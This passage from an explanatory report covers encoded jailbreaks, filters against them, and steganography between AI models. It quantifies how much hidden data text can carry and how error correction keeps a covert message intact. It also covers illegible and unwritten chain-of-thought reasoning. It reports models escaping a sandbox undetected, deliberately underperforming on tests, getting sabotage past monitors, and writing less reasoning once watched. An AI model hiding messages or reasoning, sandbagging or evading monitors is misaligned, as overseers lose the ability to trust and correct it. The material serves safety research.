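Developers can also train the model or the filter on coded examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Anthropic's earlier filters on requests they had translated, paraphrased or otherwise transformed. They also trained the input filter to block both attempts to set up coded communication and requests for replies that nobody could understand without the prompt. With the filters, the model refused over 95% of a set of attacks kept out of training, compared with 14% without them. Those figures combine many kinds of attack, so they don't measure how often coded attacks succeed.

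The second rule stops a conversation because of its form, before anyone knows whether the hidden content is harmful. That is reasonable for a filter against weapons information, where one miss could do great harm, but it could also block people who are playing with invented languages or setting puzzles.

If every encoded example in the training data is harmful, a model or filter will learn to treat encoding itself as a warning sign. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) avoids this by pairing each risky category with harmless examples in the same format, such as a request to decode "Hello World" from base64 or a question about why web addresses contain "%20". This should reduce false alarms, but it doubles the work for each encoding, and no list of examples can cover every encoding a capable model could read. Training a model to decode a request first and then apply its ordinary rules, as o1 did, may work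 better on unfamiliar encodings.

### Refusing what the filter can't read

The simplest policy is to reject any text that a filter can't interpret. It needs no decoder and covers codes that haven't been invented yet. Google's Perspective API, a tool for detecting abusive comments, already rejects text in languages it wasn't trained on, so *DecipherGuard* (2025) couldn't test it on encoded requests.

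They also tested a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It caught 16% of harmful requests in their original form and 29% after a range of disguises, so it still missed most of the disguised requests. OpenAI's moderation filter caught 77% of the original requests but only 39% of the disguised ones.

The perplexity filter also reacted to Zulu, one of the disguises the researchers used. A model trained mainly on English assigns low probability to Zulu for much the same reason it does to ciphertext. A rule against unreadable text would therefore affect people who speak less common languages, programmers whose files contain base64, and anyone trying to solve a puzzle. Anthropic's models and filters have already blocked harmless encoded text, including Sweigart's rot-13 greeting and some of the Base64Bench tasks.

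Refusing harmless coded messages barely changes the average refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues' filters raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. If one message in 10,000 were in code, blocking all of them would add at most 0.01 percentage points to the refusal rate. A developer would have to measure refusals of harmless coded messages separately to know how often they occur.

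## Hidden messages between models

A filter can recognize and block ciphertext even if it can't decode it. Steganography avoids this by hiding the message inside ordinary-looking text. Suppose two AI agents work on the same project while a monitor reads their messages. A cipher would conceal the content but reveal that the agents were hiding something, whereas a successfully hidden message would look like part of their discussion of the project.

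In 2025 there were reports of people and chatbots posting in base64. Such posts look secret, but anyone can decode base64, so they hide neither the message nor its existence.

### The warden's problem

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, starts from an older thought experiment in which two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. They may pass notes, but a warden reads every one and will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message. The warden knows everything about their method except a secret key the prisoners share. To stop them, the warden only has to distinguish notes that contain a hidden message from notes that don't, which doesn't require decoding anything.

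Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that Alice writes the note *x* when she is hiding nothing, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that she writes it when she is. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy between the two:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) · log₂ [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

The sum runs over all possible notes. If the two sets of probabilities are identical, *D* is 0 and the warden can only guess, which Cachin calls perfect security. A warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss at least a fraction 2^(−*D*) of the hidden messages, which is at least half of them when *D* is 1 bit and at least about one in 1,000 when *D* is 10 bits.

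Ciphertext is very poorly hidden by this measure. If ordinary notes are English prose and Alice's secret notes are strings like "phhw dw qrrq", no note could belong to both groups, so *D* is infinite. Cachin makes the same point with the one-time pad, a cipher whose output is indistinguishable from random bits. Its output would be perfectly hidden if the prisoners' ordinary notes were also random bits, but no warden would let them exchange such notes.

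The measure therefore depends on knowing what ordinary text looks like, and Cachin warns that the theory may fail in practice for this reason. A developer can compute how likely its model was to write each token, but may still not know what the model would have written if it weren't hiding a message.

### How much a text can carry

A writer constantly chooses between wordings that would do equally well. With *n* free choices among *k* equally natural options, there are *k*ⁿ versions of the text, so it can carry at most

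*n* · log₂ *k* bits

Fifty choices between two options carry at most 50 bits. "Meet at noon" has 12 characters, and each takes about 4.75 bits if it can be any of 26 letters or a space. The message therefore needs just over 57 bits, which takes 58 two-way choices. If Alice and Bob have agreed in advance on a list of 16 possible messages, four two-way choices are enough.

In real text, two wordings are rarely equally natural. Suppose an ordinary writer picks the first wording 70% of the time, while Alice's hidden message makes her pick each one half the time. Then *D* is about 0.12 bits per choice, and it adds up over a longer text. A warden who counts ten such choices and wrongly flags about 5% of innocent notes will miss about 62% of Alice's notes. With 100 choices and the same false alarm rate, the warden will miss less than 1%.

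Alice could avoid this by matching the 70%, but each choice would then carry at most 0.88 bits. Either way, a short signal is much easier to hide than a long document. The warden also has to know the 70% and which choices to count, and a real monitor may know neither.

### What two models would need

Cipher tests measure only some of the abilities that a covert exchange takes.

| Requirement | Evidence from cipher tests |
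|---|---|
| A scheme that both models use | Partial: models can apply a rule they find in the prompt, but a person put it there |
| Exact encoding | Direct |
| Cover text that reads naturally | None: ciphertext doesn't have to pass for anything else |
| Exact decoding | Direct |
| A reason to hide something | None: the models were following instructions |

Two models that have never been in contact would have to choose the same scheme independently. The nearest thing to evidence that they could is the bomb-defusing game, in which some models resorted to Morse unprompted. The teammates were copies of the same model, so they had learned the same famous codes. But if two copies both come up with a code, a third copy working as a monitor would probably come up with it too. A more obscure scheme would be harder for the monitor to detect but also harder to agree on, particularly since models learn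 only a little of an unfamiliar code from examples in a prompt. Two models trained together might avoid this problem by settling on a scheme during training.

Of the skills needed to hide a message, writing natural cover text may be the hardest to judge from cipher scores. Unlike enciphering a sentence, hiding a message gives the model two goals that can conflict. It has to write sensible text and make the wording fit the message. The model's tendency to choose likely words would keep the cover text natural, but could produce the wrong word where the message needed an unusual one.

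### Error correction

Reasoning models of 2025 could transcribe almost every character of a Morse passage correctly, but they still made a mistake in most passages. A hidden message could still arrive intact if it included enough redundancy to correct such errors, the same method engineers have long used to send exact messages over unreliable lines.

The simplest method is to send each bit three times and let the receiver take the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

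3*p*² − 2*p*³

because at least two of the three copies have to fail. These are the results for a message of 100 bits when 5% of the bits go wrong.

| Copies of each bit | Bits sent | Error rate after the vote | Chance that the whole message is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 300 | 0.7% | 48% |
| 5 | 500 | 0.1% | 89% |

Better error-correcting codes need much less repetition. In theory, a long message needs only about 140 transmitted bits for every 100 bits of content at this error rate. But these codes take more arithmetic, which a model without tools might get wrong. The receiver often doesn't need every bit to be right, because it can use context to correct small mistakes.

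So a small error rate is weak evidence that two models couldn't communicate covertly. But sending three copies of each bit takes three times as many choices, so in the 70% example *D* rises from about 12 bits to 36. Voting fails if the errors aren't independent, or if the receiver skips one choice and reads everything after it out of step, as happens when base64 loses a character.

### Hidden, illegible and unwritten reasoning

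Much of the worry about secret codes concerns a model's own written reasoning, which developers now monitor for signs of misbehaviour. A monitor can fail to follow that reasoning even when it contains no steganography.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility, which is whether a person can read and follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. A model reduces legibility by writing in a jumble of languages, and reduces coverage by working something out internally and writing only the result. A text with a hidden message could score well on both measures, because it reads normally and appears complete.

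Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, place steganography under a third heading, faithfulness, which means that the text reflects the computation the model actually performed. They describe a test for it. Someone rewords the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning, then checks whether the model does worse when it continues from the new version. If it does, the exact wording may have been carrying something. (A careless paraphrase that drops a useful detail would have the same effect.)

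Rewording can also be a defence. Cachin's warden only reads the notes, but a warden who reworded each one before passing it on would destroy any hidden message that depended on the choice of words. Alice could respond with a scheme that survives rewording, but her notes would then carry less hidden information.

### Reasoning that nobody can follow

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, examined 14 models and found that DeepSeek-R1, the related R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often drifted into nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters in their reasoning, then gave a coherent final answer. Claude models were notably more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible, and harder questions reduced legibility further.

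The illegible passages appeared to contribute to correct answers, since accuracy dropped by 53% when the researchers cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold. They mention steganography as one possible explanation for the passages, along with training artifacts and "vestigial" tokens, leftovers that no longer serve a purpose.

Steganography in the strict sense seems the least likely of these, since a string of random words attracts attention. If the words have a private meaning, they are closer to a cipher. They might also help without meaning anything, because every extra token gives the network more computation before it answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a set of tests from September 2026, found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to answer competition maths problems at once, scored about 12 points higher if the problems were followed by the numbers from 1 to 500,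 which had nothing to do with them. The 53% drop therefore doesn't establish that R1's odd passages contain reasoning that a better reader could decode.

Some drift seems likely because reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct final answer, whatever the reasoning before it looks like. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that more training of this kind could move models away from the human text they were first trained on. Rewarding answers that look good might also affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both.

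### Fabien Roger's forecast

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger doubted that this drift would produce a new language. He had trained Llama 3 8B and some medium-sized Anthropic models, without giving them translations, to write in an encoding, very rare online, that replaces each letter with a random name. After 160 million tokens, the models' decoded answers were mostly gibberish. The models learned Base64 and shuffled alphabets, which are common online, much more easily.

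Roger suggests that a new code would be hard for a model to learn through reinforcement learning, because neither writing the code nor reading it is useful without the other. Training would have to teach both at once from a weak signal.

Roger gave a 70% chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Pro could understand the topics in at least 99% of the reasoning of regular Transformers (the standard type of language model) trained in 2025 and 2026. He excluded models deliberately trained or prompted to be harder to understand.

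The period ends this month, but checking the forecast would require access to raw reasoning that developers mostly keep private. The forecast also sets a fairly low bar, because a model can recognise the topic of a text and still miss the important part. Roger chose topics because they are easy to check and he thought they were a decent proxy for what a monitor needs.

Davies and Bearman offer partial evidence. They note that Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model, as legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation. They also note that after an incident, OpenAI published plain-language versions of some agents' reasoning beside the originals, presumably because the originals were hard to read. GPT-6 Astra might not count, because it may not be a regular Transformer in Roger's sense. According to media reports, which OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed,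 it uses a "looped" design that does more of its reasoning internally.

The strongest objection came from readers of Roger's experiments. He had tried to force an arbitrary code on a model, while the worry is that training will find a way of writing that suits the model better than English. This could happen gradually, as the model drops small words, mixes languages and then invents compound words, and a model that had followed one step could easily read the next. Roger accepted that this made illegible reasoning within two years somewhat more plausible than he had thought, but he still expected GPT-4o to follow most of it. He thought a model was more likely to use euphemisms than a full code, and that euphemisms would be relatively weak because most harmful side projects look nothing like the work a model is supposed to be doing.

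### Reasoning that is never written

By late 2026, the clearest change was that models needed to write less. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had run on frontier models before their release. Many properties that make it possible to monitor a model were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

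The news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take about six minutes. These times measure how hard the problems are for people, and the model answers far faster. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

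Another AISI test shows how much a monitor can miss when it can't read a model's reasoning. The institute told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

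The figure of 40 minutes applies to maths. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses 37 benchmarks to estimate the task length, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time without written reasoning. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, compared with three minutes for GPT-5.5. The range is partly guesswork because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, leaving too few hard tasks to find its limit. The raw data gave 2.5 hours, and adding ten imaginary benchmarks with an assumed score of zero reduced this to 19 minutes. No single figure describes the model well, because the estimates for individual benchmarks range from 15 seconds for one type of number puzzle to 2.6 hours.

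OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, traces part of the trend to pretraining. It found that a model's unwritten reasoning improves as its perplexity, a measure of its average uncertainty about the next token, falls. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could make a model better at controlling what its reasoning reveals.

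A plausible explanation is that web pages often give an answer without the working, so a model predicts the next token better if it computes the answer internally. If so, unwritten reasoning is a by-product of better next-token prediction, which developers are already pursuing. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also reports a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and wants every frontier developer to publish its own figures. Models with lower perplexity tend to be better at almost everything, so a correlation across models can't show that perplexity is the cause. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

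### A private code or no text at all

A model could hide reasoning from a monitor by writing it in code or by not writing it down. Leaving it unwritten requires no scheme, partner or cover text, and ordinary training keeps making models better at reasoning without writing out the steps. Working in code tends to make models worse at the task. GPT-4o, for example, struggled to add numbers in base64. 凤凰网 also reports an OpenAI finding that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew that a monitor was reading it.

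Accuracy on competition maths rose from 39% for GPT-5.5 to 77% for GPT-6 Astra when the models answered without writing out steps, but scores on hiding and recovering messages barely changed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its reasoning text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When pushed to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI saw no evidence of steganographic reasoning and inferred that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

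The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calls the system card's claims that Astra can't use steganography unjustified. The criticism has some merit, since good steganography would leave little evidence. OpenAI's inference also has a weakness unrelated to steganography, because "little reasoning" now includes problems that take a talented student half an hour.

People disagree about how much a model could plan in that space. One reader of the time-horizon estimates argued that even four minutes of human-equivalent thought is enough to wonder about escaping and pick harmless-looking actions that would test the possibilities, and that a model on a long task can do this repeatedly. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes wouldn't be enough for serious long-term planning or for evading good monitors if developers were competent, but found the trend extremely concerning.

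Hidden messages may also be worth worrying about because unwritten thoughts are lost unless something carries them forward. A plan too long to work out internally has to be stored somewhere, and a plan that involves several agents has to reach the others. A few bits may be enough for that, redundancy can protect them from mistakes, and the best models can already follow an unfamiliar rule for short words almost perfectly. None of this shows that models would send hidden messages unprompted. AISI gave models explicit instructions when it tested what they can leave out of their reasoning, and it gives no figures for how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

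Copies of one model might also coordinate without any message. In the same situation, they are likely to reason similarly and could arrive at the same plan separately. They would still have to communicate anything that only one of them had seen, such as the contents of a file.
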